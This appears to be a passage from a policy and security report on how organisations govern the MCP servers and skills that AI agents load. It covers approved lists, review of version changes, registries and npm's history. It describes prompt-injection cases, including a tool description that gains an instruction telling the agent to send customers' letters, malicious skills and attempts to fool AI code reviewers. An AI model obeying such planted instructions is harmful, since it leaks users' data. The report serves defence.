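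*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined how 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents on AI covered 24 kinds of risk. The documents' last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. They rarely covered risks from several agents interacting. They covered system security more often than most other risks, and since a malicious tool or skill is mainly a security problem, third-party components are probably not among the most neglected subjects.

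However, most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described clear measures to deal with it. The team used a language model to classify the documents, after comparing several models with human reviewers in a trial on six documents.

The collection also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI. For example, the study would not count a general security rule that requires a hospital to control the software its agents load. Hung and colleagues say that limited coverage in AI documents does not prove that a risk is ungoverned.

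### Slow consensus

The most common explanation for late rules is that many parties have to agree on them. ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force three years and three months later. Its first high-risk duties will apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. The main reason for the 2026 delay to these duties was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow, which also depend on consensus, weren't ready.

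Groups that don't need everyone's agreement have been faster. OWASP published its list two months after skills first appeared. The Five Eyes agencies issued their advice eighteen months after MCP's release, even though five governments were involved. Advice is easier to agree on than duties because nobody has to comply with it.

Slow consensus therefore explains the timing of laws and formal standards well, but it is a poor excuse for a company that still had no list of approved tools in December 2026. OWASP had recommended such a list a year earlier, and a company can adopt one without anyone else's consent.

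### Reviews that happen once

Another explanation is that organisations review a component once, when they adopt it, but its publisher keeps changing it. The Five Eyes agencies' scenarios centre on this problem, and it happened in one of the earlier attacks, when postmark-mcp became harmful at its sixteenth version.

The older frameworks expect repeated reviews rather than just one. NIST's framework calls for regular monitoring. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale and have them reassessed after a substantial modification. Organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 normally have a follow-up audit each year. But these cycles are much slower than software releases. Postmark-mcp's harmful version was public for eight days before Koi reported it, and an annual audit would almost certainly have missed that period.

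Suppose the made-up insurer reviews its 40 outside tools every January, and each tool has a new version every month. Its agents would run 480 versions over the year, and reviewers would have seen 40 of them, or about 8 per cent. If the insurer pinned each tool to its reviewed version, its agents would run only those 40 versions until someone approved another. The insurer would need a quick way to approve urgent security fixes, but it would not need a new framework.

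The insurer can't pin hosted services, so it would have to rely on narrow permissions and a check at each request. One-off review is therefore a cause of lag, and a serious one for hosted services, but organisations have had the remedy for local components for years.

### Components without a contract

Supplier rules generally assume there is a supplier to deal with. US bank regulators' guidance, for example, covers the relationship from choosing a supplier to ending the contract. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses outside components mainly through suppliers, and the AI Act relies on written agreements.

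A free skill often has no supplier in this sense, and the AI Act's open-source exemption allows for that. It would be unreasonable to make a volunteer sign agreements with every company that downloads a free tool. But the exemption doesn't assign the volunteer's part of the work to anyone else. The provider of a high-risk system remains responsible for the whole system and has to get the information some other way.

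A contract would not have stopped most of the recorded attacks, so the missing contract matters less than it seems. Salesloft's customers had contracts when attackers misused Drift, and Okta protected itself with a technical setting that it could apply on its own.

Without a contract, a company has no one to warn it about problems or to hold responsible. When a component has no vendor, an employee has to record where it came from, watch for reports about it and arrange its removal in the vendor's place. This work takes staff time, which is easy to overlook when the component is free.

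### Duties that miss the parts in between

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, providers of certain AI systems and organisations that use those systems. The "send_email" server from the earlier example is a small piece of ordinary code, so it is not a model and very likely not an AI system. A skill may be only a few pages of instructions. Both can change what an agent does, but neither fits easily into the categories that carry most of the duties.

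The Act's provision on suppliers also applies only to high-risk systems. An office assistant that reads calendars and sends meeting notices is probably not high-risk, so the provision would not apply to it even without the open-source exemption. If the assistant leaked personal data, the company would still have duties under data protection law, but those duties concern the leak rather than how to vet a tool.

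The gap is narrower for high-risk systems. The provider of a recruitment agent will have to make the whole system resistant to outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, including through a component. The case is harder when an employer buys the agent and then adds a skill for ranking applicants, because under the Act anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A skill that changes how the agent ranks people might count as a substantial modification, while one that reformats dates almost certainly would not. An employee choosing skills from a public registry is unlikely to realise that one of them could give the employer those duties.

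Other rules may fill part of the gap, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. This explanation is still more convincing than most, but it mainly accounts for the lack of legal duties. The AI Act does not prevent a company from treating a skill as software and reviewing it.

### Too many owners inside the firm

Nearly every respondent to Stacklok's survey could name an owner for MCP server security. This suggests that the last explanation, that nobody inside the company owns the decision, is slightly wrong.

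A more likely problem is that several people each own part of the decision. An engineer can install a server, the security team can object to it, the head of IT controls the budget, and a business manager wants the agent working soon. Perhaps none of them has the authority to refuse a component for the whole company. Even the organisations in Schellman's survey that had assigned responsibility for agents' decisions may not have settled who decides which components those agents load.

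Organisations already have guidance on assigning responsibility, so the frameworks are not the cause of this gap. NIST has called for documented roles and responsibilities in its framework since January 2023, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend that policies define "legal accountability and risk ownership" for agents. A chief executive could name one person with the authority to refuse a tool in an afternoon. Enforcing that refusal on every laptop takes much longer, but that work can't begin properly until somebody has the authority to start it.

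### New frameworks, or old ones carried out

These causes are relevant to a wider disagreement about whether agents need their own frameworks. Some people think they do, because agents differ so much from earlier software. Others think existing security frameworks already apply and the real problem is poor implementation.

In January 2026, NIST issued its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, and it received more than 80 substantive responses in March. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that the most common position was to extend the existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations wanted NIST to add agent overlays or profiles to documents such as SP 800-53 and the AI Risk Management Framework rather than build a parallel system.

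Many respondents also treated agents as different from both ordinary software and chatbots. They said agents behave less predictably, act with delegated authority, remember earlier work and take many steps without a person involved. Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that the US government's existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. NIST's summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that basic security principles remain relevant but will need adapting.

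These respondents had a financial stake in the outcome. Large technology companies have already paid to comply with the existing frameworks and would bear much of the cost of a new one. Okta, which sells login systems, wanted agents to have their own digital identities. The amount of support for extending old frameworks is therefore weak evidence that this would work. None of the institute's ten main takeaways covers how to vet the tools and skills that agents load, so the debate may also have left out the subject on which organisations most need detail.

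The Five Eyes agencies support part of each position. They advise organisations to handle AI security "within established cyber security frameworks", because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. They also warn that standards for agents are immature and that governance designed for people doesn't always work for autonomous agents. Until standards mature, they want organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

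One way to test the two positions is to apply an old rule to the recorded attacks. Since 2020, the SP 800-53 catalogue has included controls on the software employees install, on running only approved programs, and on supply chains. Those controls support keeping a list of approved software with fixed versions, which would have protected postmark-mcp's early users and probably kept out the malicious Cursor extension. Okta's defence against the Drift attack was also a long-established control.

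ClawHub's malicious skills are a harder case. A rule that only approved software may run covers them if the company counts a skill as software, but the usual tools for enforcing that rule may not stop them. Those tools are triggered when a program starts, and an agent that reads a text file full of harmful instructions starts no new program. The rule is still sound, but it has to be enforced inside the software that hosts the agent. The harmful instructions for Air Security's test skill were never in the files under review, so a more careful review of the skill would not have helped, though limiting which sites the agent could visit would have.

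On this evidence, the second position is mostly right about components. Existing frameworks contain the main rules, and following them would have protected an organisation in most of the recorded cases. The first position is right about three details: where to enforce a block on written instructions, how to record which skills an agent activated, and what to count as an incident. Several companies that responded to NIST asked for at least one layer of enforcement outside the model, which would address the first detail. A good overlay could cover all three without a new framework.

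The choice also affects how long organisations wait. A company that believes existing rules apply can start with an approved list now and adjust it later, while one that believes agents need a new framework has a reason to wait for NIST to publish it. NIST's agent overlays had no listed draft after fourteen months.

If the lack of agent-specific advice were the main cause of lag, controls should have spread noticeably faster after OWASP's list and the Five Eyes guidance appeared. The existing surveys were too early to show whether they did. The CSA ran its survey a month after OWASP published, and Schellman finished its own in the month the Five Eyes guidance came out. Researchers could find out by surveying the same organisations again in 2027 and asking when they began to block unapproved components.

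## Which processes would close the gap

A single organisation can turn the existing rules into routine work with eight processes. Their order matters because each one uses a record from an earlier one. For instance, a reviewer can't compare an update with the approved version if nobody recorded which version was approved.

The table shows one workable arrangement. A small firm could give several of these jobs to the same person, as long as nobody approves their own request. The gateway in the table is a checkpoint that an organisation's agents go through to reach outside tools.

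| Process | Owner | Input | Decision rule | Record | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Security operations | Data from laptops, code stores and the gateway | Register every component found, or remove it | Component, version, agents using it, date last used | Agents that staff set up alone |
| Assigning an owner | Head of the team that wants the component | Inventory entry | No owner, no access | Owner, deputy, next review date | Several departments share the decision |
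| Sorting by harm | Security team and the data's owner | Data it can reach, actions it can take | The worst possible action sets the class | Class and reason | Vague descriptions of what it does |
| First review | A reviewer outside the requesting team | Code or supplier evidence, tool descriptions, a test run | Approve, approve with limits, or refuse | Version, findings, limits | Too few reviewers, slow answers from publishers |
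| Approved list | Team that runs the agents | The reviewed version | Agents load nothing else | The list and its history | Agent products that can't share one block |
| Narrow credentials | Owner of the data system | Tasks the component must do | Grant only what those tasks need, with an end date | Access granted, expiry date | Older systems that offer only broad access |
| Review of changes | Original reviewer or deputy | Comparison of old and new versions | Anything wider gets a fresh review | Differences and decision | Number of updates |
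| Removal and response | Incident team | A warning or failed check | If it may be doing harm, switch it off first | Times of warning and shutdown, credentials replaced | Unknown users, no substitute |

### Finding components and naming their owners

A company can start the other work before its inventory is complete, beginning with the agents that reach its most sensitive data and then moving on to the rest.

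Microsoft has described how it governs MCP servers internally. Its catalogue is meant to combine signals from laptops, code repositories, editors and the gateway. Much of this, including automatic detection of unknown servers, is still a goal. Microsoft makes many of the products that would supply the signals, so other companies will probably find this harder.

Inventories also go out of date quickly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a study of how MCP servers change, found that the share of remote servers still working fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent over twelve weeks. Publishers had changed or withdrawn 54.6 per cent of the servers' original tools by the latest versions. Each inventory entry therefore needs to record when an agent last used the component, so that staff can retire components nobody needs.

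Pinterest requires every MCP server except one-off experiments to have an owning team, appear in an internal registry and go through review, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Building an MCP Ecosystem at Pinterest* (2026), which quotes the company. The exception is reasonable if experiments use only invented data, but if they can use real data, staff will be tempted to avoid these requirements by calling every server an experiment.

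### Sorting by harm, then reviewing

Sorting components determines how much scrutiny each one gets. Microsoft's *Define MCP Server and Tool Approval Policy* suggests that customers sort servers by the data they read, the actions they take and whether they contact outside systems. A server that reads calendar details needs less scrutiny than one that writes to a live database.

Microsoft recommends a supplier assessment for third-party servers and a code review for those a company builds itself. It describes the servers in its own catalogue as pre-certified, but the tests it lists cover accuracy, speed and reliability, not security. It also rates the whole task as low effort, which is plausible only because the task ends with a written policy, the first of the four stages of a control.

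The first review takes more work. Before a server goes live inside Microsoft, its owner declares what it does, which data it touches, how users log in and where it runs. Reviewers check that the server matches this declaration, comes with a software bill of materials (SBOM) and has no passwords in its code. Then they connect to it as an agent would, save a copy of its tool descriptions, and test whether hidden instructions get through and whether destructive actions prompt for consent.

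People often object that review slows useful work, and it does, especially if every component gets the same review. Suppose that 25 of the made-up insurer's 40 outside tools read only harmless information, 10 read internal documents, and 5 can change customer records or send data out. If the insurer spends half an hour on each of the 25, four hours on each of the 10 and three working days on each of the 5, the reviews take about 173 hours. Giving all 40 the three-day review would take 960 hours. If the insurer sorts tools by risk in this way, most requests could get an answer the same day.

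Pinterest offers some evidence that review and heavy use can coexist. With its rule in place, 844 people made about 66,000 calls to MCP servers in a month. Microsoft reports that its reviews have become faster since every server began going through the same process, but gives no figures. Neither company can show how much more its staff would have done without review.

*Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes replacing much of the approval queue with validators, which are scripts inside a skill that check whether the agent's actions meet company standards. This could work well for skills a company writes itself. The author of a skill from outside the company would also write its validators, so the company would need to keep its own validators somewhere that author can't change them.

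### An approved list and narrow credentials

The approved list records each component, its reviewed version and a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents. If anyone alters the contents, the fingerprint no longer matches. The fingerprint should cover tool descriptions as well as code, because agents act on both. In *Securing the Integration Protocol*, the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security standards, recommends denying any new capability until someone approves it.

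*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that the software hosting an agent check each skill before loading it. The software holds a locked list of trusted signers, each with a maximum clearance. It verifies the skill's signature, then checks that both the signer and the person running the agent have clearance for work as sensitive as the skill involves. If any check fails, the skill doesn't load. A company could use this design to let a team leader approve formatting skills but not skills that handle medical records.

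Staff may still bypass the list. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that employees can now connect systems without involving an engineer. When Microsoft detects people connecting to an unapproved server, it sends them a friendly reminder and a link to register the server. This is sensible, but it doesn't reach people whose connections go undetected.

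Controlling credentials is a stronger measure. If the owner of the customer database grants access only to components on the approved list, an employee can install an unapproved tool but can't easily connect it to the database. The employee could still paste in their own password or export a file, so the company also needs to limit what ordinary accounts can download. The approved route should also be the easiest, with a searchable list of tools that staff can use immediately.

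Organisations should grant a server's permissions to each agent separately, as Microsoft advises its customers to do. The Center for Internet Security adds that a model's request to use a tool should never count as permission to use it. The server or gateway has to check each call against rules that the model cannot change.

### Reviewing what changes

Most agent software doesn't notify companies when an approved tool changes. *ETDI*, a proposal for verified tool definitions, described this problem in June 2025. More than a year later, *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asked for fresh approval when a tool began accepting a wider range of inputs, though it couldn't determine how two of them behaved.

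A company therefore has to make the comparison itself, and the rule it chooses affects both the workload and which changes pass without review. Ameur and colleagues compared 604 successive releases of 39 public MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026. The table shows how many times each rule would have required someone to reapprove an existing tool.

| Ask for approval when | Approvals needed | What can change without approval |
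|---|---|---|
| The inputs or description change | 2,004 | Behaviour hidden in the code |
| The inputs change | 1,197 | The above, and descriptions |
| The inputs allow something new | 645 | The above, and changes that only narrow the inputs |
| Requests that used to work would now fail | 617 | Hidden behaviour, descriptions, and 412 changes that allow something new |

The last rule is the usual software test for whether an update is compatible. It would have required almost as many approvals as the third rule, though for the wrong changes. In one update, a tool for running commands gained an input for choosing which program interprets them. Every old request still worked, so the update was compatible, but a company's limits on commands for the old interpreter might not work for the new one.

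For a component that reaches sensitive data, the strictest rule is worth the extra review work. Every rule would also have required approval for the 907 tools that publishers added. Including those tools, reviewers would check an average of about five tools per new release under the strictest rule, compared with just under three for the third rule. A reviewer can review all the changes in a release together.

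None of these rules would have caught the change to postmark-mcp if the inputs and description had stayed the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a less sinister example, in which two releases of a reference server for Git, a system for tracking changes to code, treated the same request differently although the relevant tool description had not changed.

Hosted tools can also change without a new version number. *ProbeID* (2026) describes sending identical requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. From day 22 onwards, seven tools gave answers different from their original ones, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. Some of these changes were expected, since one tool reported current conditions. Repeating test requests is therefore useful for finding hosted tools to review, but too unreliable for blocking them automatically.

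Automated review can reduce the work, though it makes mistakes. Docker (2025), whose software packages programs to run in isolation, checks the MCP servers in its catalogue every night for new code. Two AI reviewers, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, examine each update as a separate change request, and a critical finding blocks the update. In December 2025 Docker's staff were still reading the reports, but the company planned to approve most updates automatically later.

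Docker also assumes that the code under review might contain instructions that fool the AI reviewers, so the reviewers have no direct internet access, can't alter the code and never receive Docker's passwords. These precautions limit the damage a fooled reviewer can do, but it could still wrongly approve an update. Docker had found no malicious updates when it described the system, so its experience can't show how many the reviewers would miss.

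Scanners often miss malicious skills and flag harmless ones, so a clean scan should shorten the human review of a high-risk component but not replace it. Automatic approval is more reasonable for a low-risk component with narrow credentials, where a mistake would do little damage.

### Switching a component off

Microsoft has off switches in both the agent's software and the gateway, so it can stop a component even if one switch fails. It can also restrict a component without stopping it entirely, for example by blocking changes to data while still allowing reads. After stopping a component, the incident team has to replace every credential the component could reach, find out which agents used it and check what they did. The Trivy attack showed the risk of replacing only some credentials.

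Returning to the previous version isn't always safe. If a request to create a code repository doesn't specify who can see it, version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server makes it private, but version 1.3.0 makes it public. A company that went back to 1.3.0 during an incident could publish its own code by accident. The approved list should name a fallback version for each important component, and somebody should test it before an emergency.

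### One request from start to finish

Suppose the claims team at the made-up insurer wants its agent to tell customers how their claims are progressing. An outside developer publishes an MCP server that can search customer records. The claims manager asks to use it and becomes its owner. While adding it to the inventory, the security team finds that two employees have already installed it on their laptops and asks them to remove it until the review is finished.

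The server has four tools, which find a customer, read a claim, update contact details and export records. The export tool could copy the whole database, so the server goes in the highest-risk class even though the claims team does not plan to use that tool.

A reviewer from another team reads the code of version 3.2 and checks the packages it depends on. She confirms the publisher's identity through the publisher's own website and runs the server on invented records. She finds nothing malicious, but the server can do far more than the team needs. She approves it with limits:

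- Agents may find customers and read claims, but not update or export anything.
- The server may see names, policy numbers and the status of claims, but not bank details or medical notes.
- It must run on the insurer's own machines and may connect only to the customer database.
- Its credential expires after 90 days unless the claims manager renews it.

The team that runs the agents adds version 3.2 to the approved list, along with fingerprints of the code and all four tool descriptions. The database owner issues a read-only credential. Before customers use the agent, someone tries to export a record through it and confirms that the attempt fails.

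Two months later the publisher releases version 3.3, which fixes a known security flaw. The inputs are unchanged, which would have been enough for approval under the third rule in the table of approvals. But the description of the customer search now includes an instruction for the agent to add the customer's recent letters to each search, for better matches. The insurer also compares descriptions, so its agents stay on 3.2 while the reviewer looks at the change.

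She can't tell whether the publisher is dishonest or just careless. The risk to customers is similar either way, because the agent can read letters through another tool and would start passing them to this server. The read-only credential wouldn't prevent that, since it limits what the server can take from the database, not what the agent sends it. The block on outside connections would probably have kept the letters inside the company, but they could still have ended up in the server's logs.

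Staying on 3.2 would leave the security flaw open. The reviewer therefore checks and approves the code of 3.3, but has the gateway show agents the old description instead of the new one. She records the decision, sets a date to revisit it, and asks the publisher for an explanation.

If the server had been hosted, the insurer couldn't have stayed on version 3.2. The gateway would have had to compare descriptions at each connection and block the search tool when they changed. Claims staff would then have looked up customers by hand until the review ended.

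### What anyone has tested

Nobody has published a test of the whole sequence in a working company. Microsoft, Docker and Pinterest use parts of it, but none reports how many harmful components its process stopped or missed. The main evidence for inventories, ownership and sorting is therefore that large companies find them practical. The signature check for skills and the built-in validators are still proposals.

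Review of changes is the best tested of these processes. Ameur and colleagues staged several attacks in which an update widened what a tool would accept. In place of an AI model, they used a script that always obeyed planted instructions. Strict pinning and their own rule, which corresponds to the third in the table, both blocked every attack that was visible in the tool's inputs. The compatibility test blocked none of these. Every rule failed when a server changed its behaviour without changing the tool's inputs. Pinning and their rule also blocked all six real updates they tested that had widened a tool's powers.

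Ameur and colleagues also found that an earlier version of their own rule silently accepted 27 of 330 artificial changes that gave an agent wider powers. The corrected version accepted none. A company using the earlier version would have seen it stop many bad updates and could easily have assumed it stopped them all.

### Keeping the process when the supplier changes

Removing a component is much easier if another can replace it, but replacements are often hard to find. In a European Central Bank analysis of data from the end of 2023, 82 per cent of the critical functions that banks had outsourced externally were difficult or impossible to substitute.

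In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested software for keeping a company's rules separate from its suppliers. Their Open Process Control Plane (OPCP) sits between an agent and the services it calls. For each request, OPCP removes data the supplier doesn't need, checks that the company allows the action, rules out ineligible suppliers and chooses from the rest. The company can replace a supplier without rewriting the other rules.

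The main experiment covered twelve situations, such as a supplier refusing a request or failing to reply. Waghmare and Sufi ran 50 variants of each under four policies, for 2,400 runs. The policies were OPCP, a cautious system they had assembled from standard parts, always trying the next supplier after an error, and always stopping.

When a supplier definitely refused, OPCP found another and completed the task exactly once in each of the 50 runs. A missing reply was harder to handle, because the supplier might already have acted. If an insurer's agent asks a payment service to pay a claim and gets no reply, trying a second service could pay the customer twice. In the runs where the first supplier had acted but its reply was lost, a policy of always retrying duplicated the action every time, while OPCP stopped and recorded the outcome as unknown. OPCP also stopped in the 50 runs where the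 supplier timed out without having done anything, even though a retry would have been safe.

Waghmare and Sufi also shut down the software partway through 60 runs and restarted it with a different preferred supplier. In 25 of those runs, the action happened twice. Saving OPCP's record of past requests to disk prevented a second supplier from repeating the action, but only a check by the original supplier could stop that supplier from repeating an action it had already taken.

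OPCP accepts a new supplier if V = P ∧ C ∧ A ∧ K ∧ G(T) is true, where ∧ means "and". P, C and A are true if the company's process, data rules and permissions haven't changed. K is true if the supplier meets the technical contract. G(T) is true if the new supplier gives the expected result in every case in the test set T. Waghmare and Sufi tried 160 combinations, and OPCP accepted four. In one of those four, T was empty, so G(T) was true only because there were no cases to fail. A company copying this rule should require a minimum set of cases, including some that the supplier should refuse.

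Waghmare and Sufi tested their own product using scripted requests and artificial suppliers, with no AI model. Their results support keeping permissions and records outside the supplier's control, but don't show that an agent would handle an unknown outcome sensibly or that changing supplier would take less time. The system built from standard parts matched OPCP on every measured fault outcome, so a company may not need a new product to get the same protection.

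### What registries and publishers would have to do

A company can control what its own agents load, but it can't recall a harmful component from everyone else's machines or make publishers prove who they are. In their survey of agent skills, Jiang and colleagues recommend signing, dependency audits, monitoring and pinning, which divide the work between publishers, registries and users. A dependency audit involves keeping a map of the other skills, tools and services that a skill relies on, and checking them for known flaws. For monitoring, the agent's software watches for unexpected tool calls, heavy use of resources or attempts to reach data outside the skill's task.

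Jiang and colleagues based all four recommendations on practice with ordinary software and did not test them. The recorded attacks suggest that the four are not equally useful. In the postmark-mcp attack, for example, pinning would have protected early users, but signing would not have. Monitoring might have revealed the extra recipient on each email if someone had set the software to check for it.

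Jiang and colleagues also suggest giving a skill more freedom as it builds up a good record, and demoting it after a single violation. This is risky if the record carries over to new versions, since postmark-mcp could have built up a good record before it became harmful. Each version's record should therefore count only for that version.

Verifying publishers would address another weakness, impersonation. According to Errico and colleagues, who work for companies that sell related products, the official MCP registry required publishers to prove they controlled a domain or GitHub repository, but did not require a code review. They found two Python packages whose names suggested an official server for Slack, the workplace messaging service, although Slack had not released one. Docker labels publishers as known or community and reviews the code of both. This is the right combination because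 verifying identity exposes impostors but would not have stopped the TanStack attack.

Registries could also make changes to tools easier to see. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, reports that the registry keeps a history of each server's description, packages and addresses but not of its individual tools, so a server could add a payment tool without the registry showing it. If the registry stored a fingerprint of every tool's description and inputs, companies could compare the fingerprints before an update reached their agents.

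Rechecking only the servers that change most often would miss most description changes. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry for 89 days. Rechecking the 5 per cent of servers with the most past changes would have caught about 20 per cent of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Past changes were little help in predicting new ones because only 5 per cent of servers had ever changed their description before. About half of the changes were on newly arrived servers.

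Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its fingerprint changes, and periodically rechecking the whole registry. There were about 39 such changes a day in the last month of the study. If each recheck took 15 minutes, these changes would take just under ten hours a day to review, which two full-time reviewers could handle. This estimate covers only the short description of each server, and checking the tool descriptions that agents read would take more time.

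Shared warnings would let one discovery protect many companies. A useful warning would list the exact versions and fingerprints affected and the credentials users should replace, in a format that gateways could read automatically. The public database entry for postmark-mcp shows that this can work for ordinary packages. It is harder for copied skills, because a fingerprint no longer matches once someone has edited the copy.

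*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) lists eight things a skills system needs, including marketplace rules on ownership, takedown, repair and the hijacking of abandoned projects. No single registry can set these rules for all the others, but the Agentic AI Foundation could begin by adding a standard recall notice to both MCP and the skills standard. Li and colleagues note that the foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, now looks after both.

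Fast revocation is also risky, because a mistaken or malicious recall could disable an important tool at thousands of companies at once. ClawHub's early rule hid a skill after a few user reports, which a competitor could easily have abused. A recall should require evidence from a named reporter and agreement from a second person, and the publisher should have a quick way to appeal. Companies could then block recalled high-risk components automatically and let staff decide about the rest.

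### Agents that deal with other organisations' agents

Some suppliers are starting to put an agent behind their services, so that a customer's agent negotiates or exchanges information with the supplier's agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides such arrangements into three tiers according to who can govern them.

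| Tier | Arrangement | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations follow agreed rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared system |
| Open environments | No central authority | Each organisation for its own agents, with voluntary shared standards and public infrastructure |

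In one example, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer equipment. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days, during which the buyer lowers the limit to $10,000. The buyer's agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The buyer can't reverse the deal alone because the seller is another company. Checking the limit again just before committing would have prevented the mistake, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to cancel.

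Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations in the federated tier share a way to identify each agent and the organisation responsible for it. Each organisation would sign a record of its own agents' actions and add it to a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The signature would stop an organisation from later changing its account, though it wouldn't prove that an action took place.

The framework is a set of options drawn from research and interviews with industry, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is also ahead of most current practice, since Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connect agents to each other on purpose. Its most useful warning for now is that a company may wrongly think it is in the first tier. An agent may now run a service that a person or a fixed program used to run, and the customer might not notice. Supplier contracts could require notice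 before such a change, so that the customer could review the service again.

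## How long earlier supply-chain controls took

Nobody has timed all eight processes in a working company, so the best guide to how long they might take is the history of similar controls. npm, the JavaScript registry, has one of the longest public records of a registry tightening its rules. US policy on SBOMs shows how far a government got in making suppliers account for their software. The deadlines in laws on supplier risk show how much time officials thought firms would need.

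In *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (2026), security practitioners Badlani and Bansal use npm's history to argue that agents have put supply-chain security back to the beginning. They count 15 years from npm's launch to the day it cancelled its oldest type of publishing credential. The figure is about right, but for much of that time nobody was trying to build the controls.

### npm from first proposal to the end of old tokens

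In *Preview*, Schlueter (2009) proposed npm on a programmers' mailing list on 30 September 2009. He planned a first version with no version numbers and no checksums, which show whether a file has been altered. The next day, another programmer asked for packages to come with signed certificates. Schlueter replied that this was important but could wait until after the test version, and predicted that if npm grew, "it will be the target of attacks".

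In a later post on the npm blog, Schlueter recalls that for a while anyone could publish under any package's name, and that an honour system was enough because only four or five people knew the registry existed. Schlueter gives no launch date, but dates the code of the first published package to May 2010. The figures in the table start from the 2009 proposal because that date is certain. Starting from May 2010 would shorten each by about eight months.

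| Step | Date | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login offered to everyone | 4 October 2017 | 8.0 |
| Two-factor login required for the top 100 packages | 1 February 2022 | 12.3 |
| Two-factor login required for all high-impact packages | 1 November 2022 | 13.1 |
| Provenance generally available | 26 September 2023 | 14.0 |
| Trusted publishing generally available | 31 July 2025 | 15.8 |
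| Old tokens cancelled | 9 December 2025 | 16.2 |

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. GitHub's *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) defines a high-impact package as one with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 other packages depending on it. Trusted publishing lets a project's automated build system publish with a credential that lasts only for that job, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). It replaces stored tokens, which a thief can copy and use later.

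Badlani and Bansal say npm provenance became generally available in October 2023, but GitHub's *npm provenance general availability* (2023) is dated 26 September. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

### How much of that time went into building

npm introduced optional two-factor login in 2017, when its registry already held more than 550,000 packages. It said at the time that leaked npm credentials had never caused a major security incident. A year later, it let maintainers require a second factor for changes to a particular package. npm planned to encourage maintainers of popular packages to use the setting, according to its *Two-factor authentication protection for packages*.

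*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen publishing credentials, the earliest from 2018. GitHub bought npm in 2020 and announced in November 2021 that it would require two-factor login for popular packages. GitHub explained that detecting takeovers in as little as ten minutes did not solve the underlying problem of weak account security (GitHub, 2021).

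GitHub moved fairly fast once it had decided, extending the requirement to the top 100 packages 78 days after the announcement and to all high-impact packages after 351 days. During that year its engineers had to add support for hardware security keys and improve account recovery, according to GitHub's *Enrolling all npm publishers in enhanced login verification* (2021). GitHub's *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) describes a plan to test a related login check on every account for two 24-hour periods before making it permanent.

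GitHub cancelled the old tokens even faster. On 14 September 2025, it learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread by stealing maintainers' credentials and publishing infected versions of their packages. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and announced that it would cancel the old tokens, which it did 86 days after learning of the worm.

The cancellation of npm's classic tokens still ran late. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) scheduled it for mid-November, and GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) then set the date at 19 November, but it happened on 9 December. That day, GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced that GitHub had temporarily restored an older login route, because removing it had caused trouble for people using early versions of Yarn, another package installer.

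npm cancelled its old tokens 16 years after the proposal and 86 days after the worm. The 86-day figure leaves out work that GitHub had already done. Maintainers could give up their old tokens that autumn only because trusted publishing and a newer kind of token already existed. npm's provenance feature had also taken more than a year to build, according to Sigstore (2023), the free signing service behind it.

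The work is still unfinished, because some of the newer tokens can skip the second factor. Since July 2026 these tokens can no longer change who controls a package, but they can still publish one. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target for ending their ability to publish, more than 17 years after Schlueter's proposal.

### Offering a control and getting people to use it

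Combs (2022) reported in *GitHub starts 2FA transition for all contributors* that only 6.44 per cent of npm users had turned on two-factor login by May 2022, more than four years after npm first offered it. Many npm accounts probably never publish anything, so the figure exaggerates the risk. It still shows that a registry can expect few users to turn on a voluntary setting.

Provenance has had a similar reception. To create a provenance record, a maintainer builds the package on a cloud service such as GitHub Actions. The service issues a short-lived identity token for the job, and Sigstore exchanges the token for a certificate. A single-use key then signs a record of the source code and build instructions. Sigstore stores the record in a public log, and npm checks the signature before accepting the package. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explains that this removes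 a weakness of older methods, which required someone to look after a long-term signing key.

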